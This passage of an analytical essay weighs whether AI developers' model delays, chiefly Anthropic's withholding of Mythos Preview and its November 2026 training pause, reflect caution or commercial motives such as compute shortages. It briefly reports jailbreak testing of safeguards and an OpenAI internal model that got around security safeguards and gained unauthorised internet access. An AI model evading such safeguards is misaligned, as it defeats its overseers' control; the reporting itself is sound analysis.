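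But Google had plenty of reasons to wait that had nothing to do with protecting the public. It made most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced searches. It also risked damaging its reputation for accuracy. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff in December 2022 that the company faced more reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. Google might well have held LaMDA back just as long even if it had been indifferent to harm.

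Anthropic had no search business and hardly any public reputation in 2022, so these motives can't explain its delay. But it may have lacked the computers and engineers to serve a chatbot, which would have given it a self-interested reason to wait. Google had more than enough of both.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind Google's chatbots, left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Its users mostly wanted to talk with invented characters, and a product for that is easier to get right than a general assistant. Still, the release shows that a start-up with few staff could put a chatbot online that year.

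OpenAI and Google had not launched a general chatbot by the autumn of 2022, so holding one back did not require unusual caution. But Character.AI had launched one, and OpenAI was selling access to its models. For a rough estimate, suppose a careless company in Anthropic's position would have waited half the time, and a cautious one always. An observer who began with a 0.4 probability that Anthropic was cautious, or odds of 2 to 3, would double those odds to 4 to 3 after learning of the delay. That is a probability of about 0.57, a little higher than the 0.5 for OpenAI after GPT-2.

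Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess that a careless company would have waited half the time. If a 2022 business plan showed that Anthropic had expected to sell Claude that summer, the guess should fall to perhaps one in ten, and the probability of caution would rise to 0.87. A memo showing that the servers could not handle the load would raise the guess. If it rose to nine in ten, the delay would increase the probability of caution only from 0.4 to about 0.43.

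## Computing shortages and unfinished products as the real reason for a delay

A developer gives up little by holding back a model it could not have served or that customers would not have bought. Both possibilities weaken the case that Anthropic acted out of caution in 2022, when it was a small company that had never run a public product. By the spring of 2026 it was a very large business, but demand for its models was growing faster than its supply of computers. Critics again suspected that a decision announced as a safety measure had been made for practical reasons.

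The capacity objection depends on what else the computers could be doing. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, all running its older model and each earning $1 million a month. It finishes a new model that would earn $1.2 million a month per unit, with enough customers to fill 30 units. Releasing it would mean taking 30 units from the older model, so the developer would gain $36 million a month and lose $30 million, for a net gain of $6 million. An outsider who looked only at the new model's likely sales would estimate the revenue lost by withholding the model at $36 million a month, which is six times too high unless the developer had 30 idle units.

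If the new model needed so much computing that it earned only $0.9 million per unit, releasing it would lose the developer $3 million a month. Even a developer with no interest in safety would then wait for cheaper computers. The example leaves out customers who go to a rival while they wait. Losing them could make a delay expensive even when every computer is busy.

Even a careless developer would hold back an unfinished model. A model that is no better than the one already on sale brings in little new revenue, and a disappointing launch may hurt the company's reputation.

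### Two models that Meta and OpenAI postponed in 2025

In April 2025 Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of a new family of models. Meta had not finished training it, but said that it already beat leading competitors on several mathematics and science tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed the release until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and that some staff doubted it was worth releasing. In July The New York Times also attributed the delay to poor performance in internal tests. Meta then overhauled its AI work and, a year after the preview, launched a different family called Muse. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* judged the first Muse model competitive but not among the very best.

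Neither newspaper gave safety as a reason for the Behemoth delay. Meta could easily have given a safety explanation, though, and outsiders would have struggled to refute it. Outsiders know about the model's weak performance because people inside the company talked to reporters. The case is also a reason to be wary of test scores that a company publishes itself, since Meta had published good scores for Behemoth and still had no product it wanted to sell.

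OpenAI's downloadable model is a harder case. The company postponed it twice before releasing it on August 5, 2025. In June, Altman said that researchers had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait, so the first delay was for a better product. The second, in July, was for safety tests. On the day Altman announced the second delay, as TechCrunch noted, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model. A company facing new competition might want a few more weeks even if it had no worries about safety.

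OpenAI did carry out safety tests. When it released the model, it published a study in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high capability. The tests make the stated reason for the delay believable, although OpenAI might have run them without moving the date. Waiting three and a half weeks also lost OpenAI no sales of the model, because it was giving the model away, and may have protected sales of its paid ones.

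### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations could use it. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found most of them without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

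An attacker who finds a flaw must still work out how to exploit it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's skill at this second step was a primary reason for the restricted rollout. They had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and to combine them, which is why the rollout gave defenders a head start.

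Once their free credits ran out, the selected organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Maintainers of this software, who are often volunteers, could apply for access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the terms limited partners to cybersecurity work.

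Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to eventually offer everyone models of the same class. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable model. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back, so it could not later claim that a written rule had forced the decision. It also wrote that the decision was "largely due to" the model's hacking abilities, which means there may have been other reasons.

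Unlike Behemoth, Mythos Preview was a working product when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, and many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 82% on a test of long coding tasks, against 75.1% for the best competing model. The gap on graduate-level science questions was tiny (94.5% against 94.3%). These are Anthropic's own scores, but customers who had tried the model wanted it, and Anthropic had set a price.

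A defender and a sceptic could both call the model unfinished in another sense, because it lacked the safeguards that Anthropic wanted. A cautious developer would not consider a model ready to sell if it helped criminals. The two sides would disagree about whether a careless company would have sold Anthropic's model anyway.

Outsiders can check what each of the main explanations predicts. If Anthropic was being cautious, it should have chosen users who do defensive work and released the model more widely once it had safeguards. If it was short of computing capacity, it should have charged high prices, limited the use of its other products and released the model when more capacity arrived. If it wanted publicity, its claims should have gone further than the evidence supported.

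### Signs that Anthropic was short of computers

Anthropic was rationing its products before it announced Mythos Preview. On March 26 it told Claude users that their session allowances would run out faster at busy times. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee who expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. On March 25 Anthropic had logged repeated errors across its services in *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). The errors are weaker evidence of a computing shortage, because the log gives no cause and software fails for many reasons.

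Anthropic ran short of computing because it grew faster than it had planned. Its annual revenue, projected from its latest sales, had passed $30 billion by early May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Amodei has said that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year, while the company was planning for its computing to grow tenfold.

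Stratechery made the best case that this shortage influenced the Mythos decision. Anthropic could not properly serve the models it already sold, and releasing a more demanding one would have made matters worse, particularly among subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use. Restricting the model to a limited number of wealthy companies avoided the problem. Stratechery did not conclude that the danger was invented, and it supported using Mythos to fix software early on the grounds that if this model was not a serious threat, a later one would be.

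Mythos Preview's price is consistent with a computing shortage. It cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, which was priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The investor Tunguz quoted a draft announcement, leaked in March, that called Mythos Preview "very expensive to serve". Outsiders don't know how much more computing it needed than Opus, but if it needed five times as much, Anthropic would have earned the same revenue per computer from either model and lost none by keeping its computers on Opus.

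Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* described a wave of user complaints that Claude had become worse at complicated work, along with speculation that Anthropic was diverting computing power to Mythos. Anthropic said it had changed how much reasoning its coding tool did by default, a setting users could change back, but denied that the change was related to computing constraints or Mythos. That charge was narrower than Stratechery's, so Anthropic could have been telling the truth about the coding tool and still have held Mythos back partly to save capacity.

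The people who talked most about Anthropic's computing shortage had their own reasons to do so. After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for investors and customers, sent its own investors a note claiming an advantage in computing capacity. US officials wanted to keep their own access to the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. Officials cited security, but also feared that extra users would leave less capacity for the government.

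Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120, so it presumably believed that it could serve that many. After the White House refused the expansion, the exclusion of the other 70 or so organisations was no longer Anthropic's choice, and that part of the delay is not evidence of the company's caution.

### New capacity and the launch of Fable 5

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of a SpaceX data centre. It expected to gain more than 300 megawatts within the month, from over 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers, stopped lowering those limits at busy times, and let programmers make more requests to its Opus models. Its other large deals would take longer to add capacity. Amazon was to provide nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and capacity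 from Google and Broadcom would begin to arrive only in 2027.

About five weeks after the SpaceX announcement, the public got Claude Fable 5.

| 2026 | Who could use the new models | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff | |
| March 26 | | Anthropic tightens session limits at busy times |
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | |
| May 6 | | SpaceX deal; Anthropic raises usage limits |
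| June 2 | 150 more organisations | |
| June 9 | The public, with some abilities blocked | Subscribers get two weeks' access, longer if capacity allows |

(The June 2 expansion appears in a news item beside The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.)

The order of events is consistent with a computing shortage. Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was 60% less than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the earlier model or somewhat stronger. Anthropic had either found a cheaper way to run a model of this quality, or obtained enough computers to charge less, or both. In any of these cases, the model it launched in June was a better commercial product than the one it withheld in April.

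But the order of events also fits caution, because the safeguards arrived in the same nine weeks. Anthropic said in April it would build them before any wide release, and it launched with them in June. The timing alone therefore doesn't establish whether the company was waiting for safeguards, computers or both.

If Anthropic was waiting for both, it gave up more late in the delay than at the start. In April it had no spare computers, so a wider release would have come largely at the expense of its other products. Anthropic gave up more by waiting as the SpaceX capacity came online during May. That period may have lasted only a few weeks, and an outsider who counts all nine weeks equally will overestimate the sacrifice.

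### What a shortage leaves unexplained

A shortage explains why Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview into its subscriptions in April. It doesn't explain as well why the company refused to sell the model to most businesses at any price, even to a law firm or drug company that would gladly have paid five times the price of Opus. A seller with too little stock can raise the price until demand matches supply. Anthropic did something similar in June, when customers who paid per use got Fable 5 in full and only subscribers faced a possible cut-off. It could also have sold Mythos Preview per use in April, at that month's much higher price or an even higher one.

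Stratechery suggested another commercial motive, which was to stop competitors from copying the model through distillation, or training a cheaper model on its answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Withholding a model prevents this, but Anthropic could have prevented most of it by selling only to established companies whose identity it had checked, without limiting them to cybersecurity work.

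That restriction on use is better evidence of caution than the list of partners. Five of the eleven outside launch partners (Amazon, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia) also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so it had business reasons to please them. They also make some of the world's most widely used software and hardware, so they would be on any sensible list of defenders. Nobody can tell from the names which consideration came first. But a company merely rationing a scarce product among its favourite customers would have let them use it for whatever they valued most, and would have had little reason to offer access to volunteers who maintain free software.

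The free credits, worth up to $100 million, are less impressive. That was a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue that spring, and the figure is based on list price rather than what the credits cost to provide. Still, the credits show that Anthropic could spare some capacity for Mythos Preview while its ordinary customers were hitting limits.

### Whether the safeguards were ready in June

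The speed of the change made some observers suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. A sceptic might conclude either that the danger was never as great as Anthropic had suggested in April, or that it was and the company cut its testing short once it had enough computing power to sell the model.

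Neither reading fits everything Anthropic did. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) recalls that the company had first deemed the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic then released a public version only with safeguards. It blocked hacking and most questions about biology and chemistry, including many from legitimate researchers, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. These measures make the product worse for some of the customers most able to pay for it. A computing shortage does not explain them, since the blocks affect fewer than one session in twenty and save little computing.

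In over 1,000 hours of testing the blocks, outsiders whom Anthropic rewarded for finding weaknesses did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards whatever the request. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test before the launch, and Anthropic launched anyway. Anthropic argued that nobody could rule out such methods completely, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

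When the US government restricted both models in June because of a technique for getting around the safeguards, Anthropic replied that other models, including its own weaker Claude Opus 4.8, could have supplied the same information. If that is true, the episode is weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. It does suggest that Anthropic's judgement of when safeguards are good enough was open to dispute. Anthropic published no test in April that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders cannot check whether it waited until the safeguards were ready or decided they were ready when it wanted to launch.

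### Whether the danger was real

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, few outsiders could test its claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Marcus quoted a sceptic who objected to a company announcing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The sceptic did not doubt all the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. DeepLearning.AI's article noted that 99% of the flaws the model found were still unfixed, and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had confirmed.

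Anthropic could not describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code to confirm that the text has not been changed. Anthropic promised to reveal the details once the software's developers had fixed the flaws. If it had invented the flaws, it would have risked being exposed, so the hashes made its claims more believable before anyone could check them.

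Independent evidence arrived within weeks. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, with the clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* emphasised the institute's finding that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

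The fullest review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published two days after the Fable 5 launch. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had judged the two models equal. Epoch attributed this to several published scores that came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to several older tests on which both models scored too near the maximum for a difference to show clearly.

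Epoch found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and an organisation that searches more can find more flaws even if its tools are no better than before. Epoch could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of this funding.

Other tests suggest that earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. AISLE, a start-up that uses AI for this purpose, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code, and a mistake is much easier to spot in a short passage than among millions of lines. The result shows that these models could do part of the job. They could do all of it if searching all the code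 were cheap enough, which is plausible because many copies can search at the same time.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because experts and several AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real flaw of low severity and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

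Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, and that its advantage in finding them probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. It thought that making these abilities widely available would force defenders to fix software much faster. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills. The prediction that a company seeking publicity would overstate its case therefore partly holds for finding flaws but fails for exploiting them, the skill that Anthropic's researchers said had worried them most.

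This test can show that a company exaggerated, but not whether a truthful company welcomed the attention. A frightening claim is better publicity if it turns out to be accurate. DeepLearning.AI was therefore consistent in writing that the caution might be justified and that the announcement still had "elements of a publicity stunt".

### Why a real danger does not make a delay costly

Evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous does not show that withholding it was a sacrifice, though many of Anthropic's defenders drew that conclusion. The danger determines how much harm a delay prevents, but the sacrifice depends on what the company would have earned from a release, and even a very dangerous model can be unprofitable to release in a given month.

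A developer can also have several sincere reasons for the same delay. A shortage of computers makes the delay a weaker signal of caution, as low forgone revenue did in the worked example on costly signals, but it does not imply that the developer cared any less about the harm. Critics can therefore point to a shortage without accusing anyone of lying.

A real danger can make a delay weaker evidence of caution, because it gives even a careless company selfish reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, lost customers and provoked the government. DeepLearning.AI's article also mentioned potential damage to the company's brand. If the company is short of computers as well, avoiding such losses may be worth more to it than the sales it gives up by waiting, and then its delay is no evidence of caution. A delay would be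 stronger evidence if the model were harmless, because the company would have no such losses to avoid.

The article also said that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' has little to lose by waiting. As a rough check, Epoch's index put Mythos Preview about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic waited only about two months to launch Fable 5. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and most customers do not buy a model for its hacking skills. A leading company that waits also gives up time when it could charge the most and win customers from rivals.

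Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. It probably did to some extent, because a number of businesses would have bought the model in April at almost any price. It's much less certain that the loss was large, because Anthropic was struggling to supply its existing customers and its revenue was growing at a record pace. Figures for how much each computer earned when running Mythos Preview and when running Opus would largely settle this, but only Anthropic has them.

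Without those figures, an observer has to guess how often a careless company in Anthropic's position would have turned away those buyers. If it would have done so half the time, a starting belief of 0.4 that Anthropic is cautious rises to 0.57, the same figure as for the early Claude. If fear of blame and the prospect of attention would have led it to do so eight times in ten, the belief rises only to about 0.45. An estimate of 0.45 seems too low, mainly because the cybersecurity-only terms and the blocks on Fable 5 cost sales and saved hardly any computing.

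Later restrictions on the same abilities make a computing shortage less persuasive as the whole explanation. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who must qualify before it will relax its blocks on hacking. The tiers cover Mythos 5.1 and two less powerful models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A developer that only wanted to save computing power would ration its most demanding models and let customers use the others freely. Anthropic instead restricted one kind of use across all three, six months after the Mythos announcement and five months after the SpaceX deal. A lack of computers could not explain that restriction, though fear of lawsuits or of the government could explain it just as well as concern for the victims of an attack.

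## Measuring the price of a delay: Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

Only Anthropic knows what it gave up by holding back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. When it next announced a slowdown, on November 30, its shares had been trading on the Nasdaq for eleven days, so outsiders could look to the share price for evidence. The shares rose by almost 16% that day. If investors were reacting to the delay, they apparently thought it would cost the company nothing, or even make it money.

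### Four measures in one essay

Amodei's essay of that day described four measures, which affect different things and end at different times.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, due to start in November | January at the earliest |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, its most capable ones | When its misuse classifiers have improved |
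| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |
| Staff transfers | Work on capabilities by dozens of technical staff, and by over 100 more who are now moving | No date given |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei explained the training delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to make the model behave more reliably as people intend. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied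 by January.

News reports led with different measures. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release pause, while the Associated Press's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with the training delay. Constantin's headline could make readers think that customers will get the next model in January, when Anthropic will only be starting to train it.

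A cost estimate has to treat each measure separately. Only the release pause withholds finished models, and it loses sales immediately. Constantin reports that it had already delayed some launches, but an outsider would need to know which ones and by how long to estimate the loss. The training delay loses sales only later, when the next model would otherwise have gone on sale. The waiting period and the staff transfers don't reduce what customers can buy now, but they slow the research behind future products.

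### The share price on November 30

Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, which was less than half of the day's gain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives the opening and early-afternoon prices, and its *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives the gain at the close.

| New York time, November 30 | Price | Change from Friday's close of $91.88 |
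|---|---|---|
| 8:53 a.m., before trading opened | | More than 3% |
| 9:30 a.m., opening | $96.63 | 5.2% |
| 9:47 a.m. | $100.02 | 8.9% |
| 1:27 p.m. | $102.32 | 11.4% |
| 4:00 p.m., close | About $106 | 15.9% |

Some of any day's gain comes from the market as a whole. Economists therefore calculate an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Suppose a share rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2%. If the share normally moves in step with the market, its expected return is 2% and its abnormal return is 3 percentage points. If it normally moves twice as far as the market, its expected return is 4% and its abnormal return is 1 percentage point.

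The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on the same exchange as Anthropic's, rose 1.45% on November 30. If Anthropic's shares normally move in step with the index, their abnormal return was 15.86 − 1.45 = 14.41 percentage points. If they normally move twice as much, it was 15.86 − 2.90 = 12.96 percentage points. In both cases, the market's rise accounts for very little of the rise in Anthropic's shares.

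The calculation can't show that the essay explains the rest. Analysts usually study months of earlier prices to learn how closely a share follows the market and how much it varies on ordinary days. Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading, and its share price swung widely during them. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The following week they fell below the IPO price of $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that on the Friday before the essay, the shares rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%. That is an abnormal return of 8.67 percentage points on a day when Anthropic had announced no delay.

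Monday's rise also began early. The shares were already up more than 3% at 8:53 a.m., fourteen minutes before Axios published its first report on the essay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Some traders may have read the essay by then, but they had other reasons to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was to add Anthropic to one of them the next day, as EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) explained that morning. Funds that copy such an index have to buy the shares it includes, and they usually do so close to the date of the addition.

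The Chinese financial site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) instead attributed the rise to rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations, and didn't mention the delay. The rumours about encryption were also still circulating. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell computer security, gained more than 10% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St., so whatever lifted them may also have lifted Anthropic. The investment bank Baird began covering Anthropic that week with a buy recommendation, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported.

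An abnormal return combines the effects of everything investors learned in the period it covers, so a longer period makes it harder to isolate the effect of one event. By December 3 the shares were near $120, about 30% above their price before the essay, but fresh news about cryptography had also come out by then.

Even on a quiet day, the cost of the delay would probably have been too small to detect in the share price. 金融界 put Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its sales at the end of October, at $81 billion. Six weeks of that is about $9.3 billion, or less than 0.8% of the roughly $1.2 trillion the company was worth on the Friday. The delay would have lost Anthropic only part of that revenue. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, launching it six weeks late would lose around $1.9 billion, or about 0.15% of the company's value. Nobody could detect that in a share price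 that moves 10% in a day. The loss would be much larger if Anthropic permanently lost customers to a rival, but daily price swings could hide even a loss of several percent.

### Why a rise would weaken the signal

If the delay did cause the shares to rise, it would be weaker evidence of caution, though supporters might welcome the rise as proof that responsible behavior is profitable.

The gross cost of a delay is everything the developer gives up by waiting, such as sales, its lead over rivals and the time of its staff. The net cost is what remains after subtracting what the developer gets in return, such as publicity, protection from lawsuits, or other work for the idle computers. The signalling argument needs the net cost, and specifically the net cost to a developer that doesn't care about the harm. (The worked example on costly signals counted a reputation for caution separately, because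 its value depends on what observers conclude.)

That example shows how investors who care only about money should value a delay. Delaying made the developer worth 30 less to them in case (a), where a delay proved caution, and 30 more in case (d), where it proved nothing. The loss in case (a) was 80 in revenue, partly offset by a reputation worth 50. A fall in Anthropic's shares, if the delay had clearly caused it, would therefore have been better evidence of caution than a rise.

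This argument has limits, because investors can be wrong and the sincerity of the decision depends on what the company expected when it made it. If Amodei thought the shares would fall and went ahead anyway, their rise doesn't make the decision less sincere. The essay also combined the delay with proposals for a federal law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too. Investors may have liked the prospect of such a law, or of a company that gets on well with regulators. But an incautious Anthropic could have published the proposals without delaying anything, so this gain offsets the cost of the delay only to the extent that the delay made the proposals more persuasive.

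A six-week delay to one training run probably saves little money, because the company is still bound by the computing deals it has signed, though investors may also have hoped for lower spending. The delay does free computers for other work. As with Mythos Preview, if Anthropic had customers waiting for capacity, it recovered some of the delay's cost through sales of existing models.

### What Anthropic gets back from the six weeks

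Much of what Anthropic planned to do during the delay is useful to any developer. Model weights are an AI company's most valuable property, so even a reckless developer would want to protect them from theft. It would also want to fix security problems like the more than 18,000 that Anthropic says it found and fixed in its internal systems. Better alignment can improve the product, since customers want a model that follows their instructions. Better classifiers would let Anthropic end the release pause and start selling again. The costs of this work are partly reducible, because the developer recovers some of them when it launches the model.

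The delay might also have fit Anthropic's existing plans. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as part of a natural cycle. If so, the gross cost was small too. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Insiders and evaluators make an outright lie risky, but they would not necessarily expose a real delay that happened to come at a convenient time.

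The timing had other advantages. The new Congress takes its seats in January, and Amodei was asking it for legislation. Ortutay reports that the company had already raised $81 billion from its stock market debut on November 19, so it didn't need the announcement to sell those shares. But holders of up to 303 million more shares could become free to sell on December 15, and they would benefit from any lasting rise in the share price. This is a reason to discount the announcement somewhat, but it isn't evidence that anyone chose the date with the sale in mind.

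Waiting six weeks would also lose Anthropic less ground because a leading competitor had recently been delayed too. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Google DeepMind, however, had given no sign of slowing. The day before Amodei's essay, it credited AI that helps improve AI for the latest jump in its Gemini models.

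Amodei cites Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and parts of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it really hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

The staff transfers are harder to explain as commercial self-interest than the training delay is. Nolan reports that the dozens of people who had already moved came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running models for users), and that they moved indefinitely. The next hundred or more include several senior leaders. Such people are scarce, and a company interested only in keeping its lead would be reluctant to take them off that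 work. Some will build the classifiers that Anthropic needs to resume releases, which serves its commercial interests, but alignment research takes longer to benefit the company. Anthropic can still move the staff back, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

An observer starts with a 0.4 probability that Anthropic is cautious. To conclude that it is more likely cautious than not, the observer would need to think an incautious company less than two-thirds as likely as a cautious one to take the same steps. The training delay alone is probably not enough evidence for that conclusion, because it is short, partly recoverable and had many side benefits, but it may be enough when combined with the staff transfers and the release pause.

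### Two or three days of delay

The delay's effect can also be measured in time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

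The estimate is the median result from the group's computer model of how AI progress accelerates as AI systems take over more of the research. The results vary widely with the model's assumptions. The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and their AI systems can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, then use them when the run begins. Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks, so the effect is as if 6% of the work toward dangerous capabilities stopped for six weeks while the rest continued.

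Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A larger uncertainty is whether the model correctly predicts how AI research will accelerate, which nobody can check yet. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and was noticeably warmer about the 14-day wait, although the group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Lifland estimated the delay's benefit, meaning the extra time it gives the world, while Amodei described a company's position in a race. Anthropic could launch six weeks late and lose customers even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. But the same reasoning limits both the benefit to the world and the loss to the company. If six more weeks of research let Anthropic make up most of the lost time, its next model will not come out six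 weeks late, and the company will lose less by waiting than Amodei's comparison suggests.

### How a withheld model speeds up its maker

A company may still use a model internally while withholding it from the public. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and fifteen weeks before the public got Claude Fable 5. If they used it to help design or train later models, withholding it from the public did not slow that work.

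Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did. Over fifteen weeks, or 105 days, they would do 21 extra days' worth of research. The company could get this benefit even if it also sold the model, but withholding the model leaves more computers for the company's own research and keeps rivals from getting the same help. For an incautious developer, both effects reduce the net cost of withholding a release.

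This matters more as models get better at AI research. Constantin notes that, a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) treats an outside assessment by the evaluation group METR, published on November 5, as substantial evidence that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is less than two years away unless somebody slows development. Even if that forecast is wrong, a policy that restricts only public release does not cover the developer's own use of the model, which could speed up development most.

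Internal use also affects what kind of caution a withheld release can reveal. A developer worried that AI is improving too fast for anyone to control has reason to keep a new model from its own researchers, while one worried only about criminal misuse does not. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April while staff used it was therefore evidence, at most, of concern about misuse. The 14-day wait concerns the speed of development, so it bears on the worry about control that the April decision couldn't reveal.

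### Whether fourteen days is long enough

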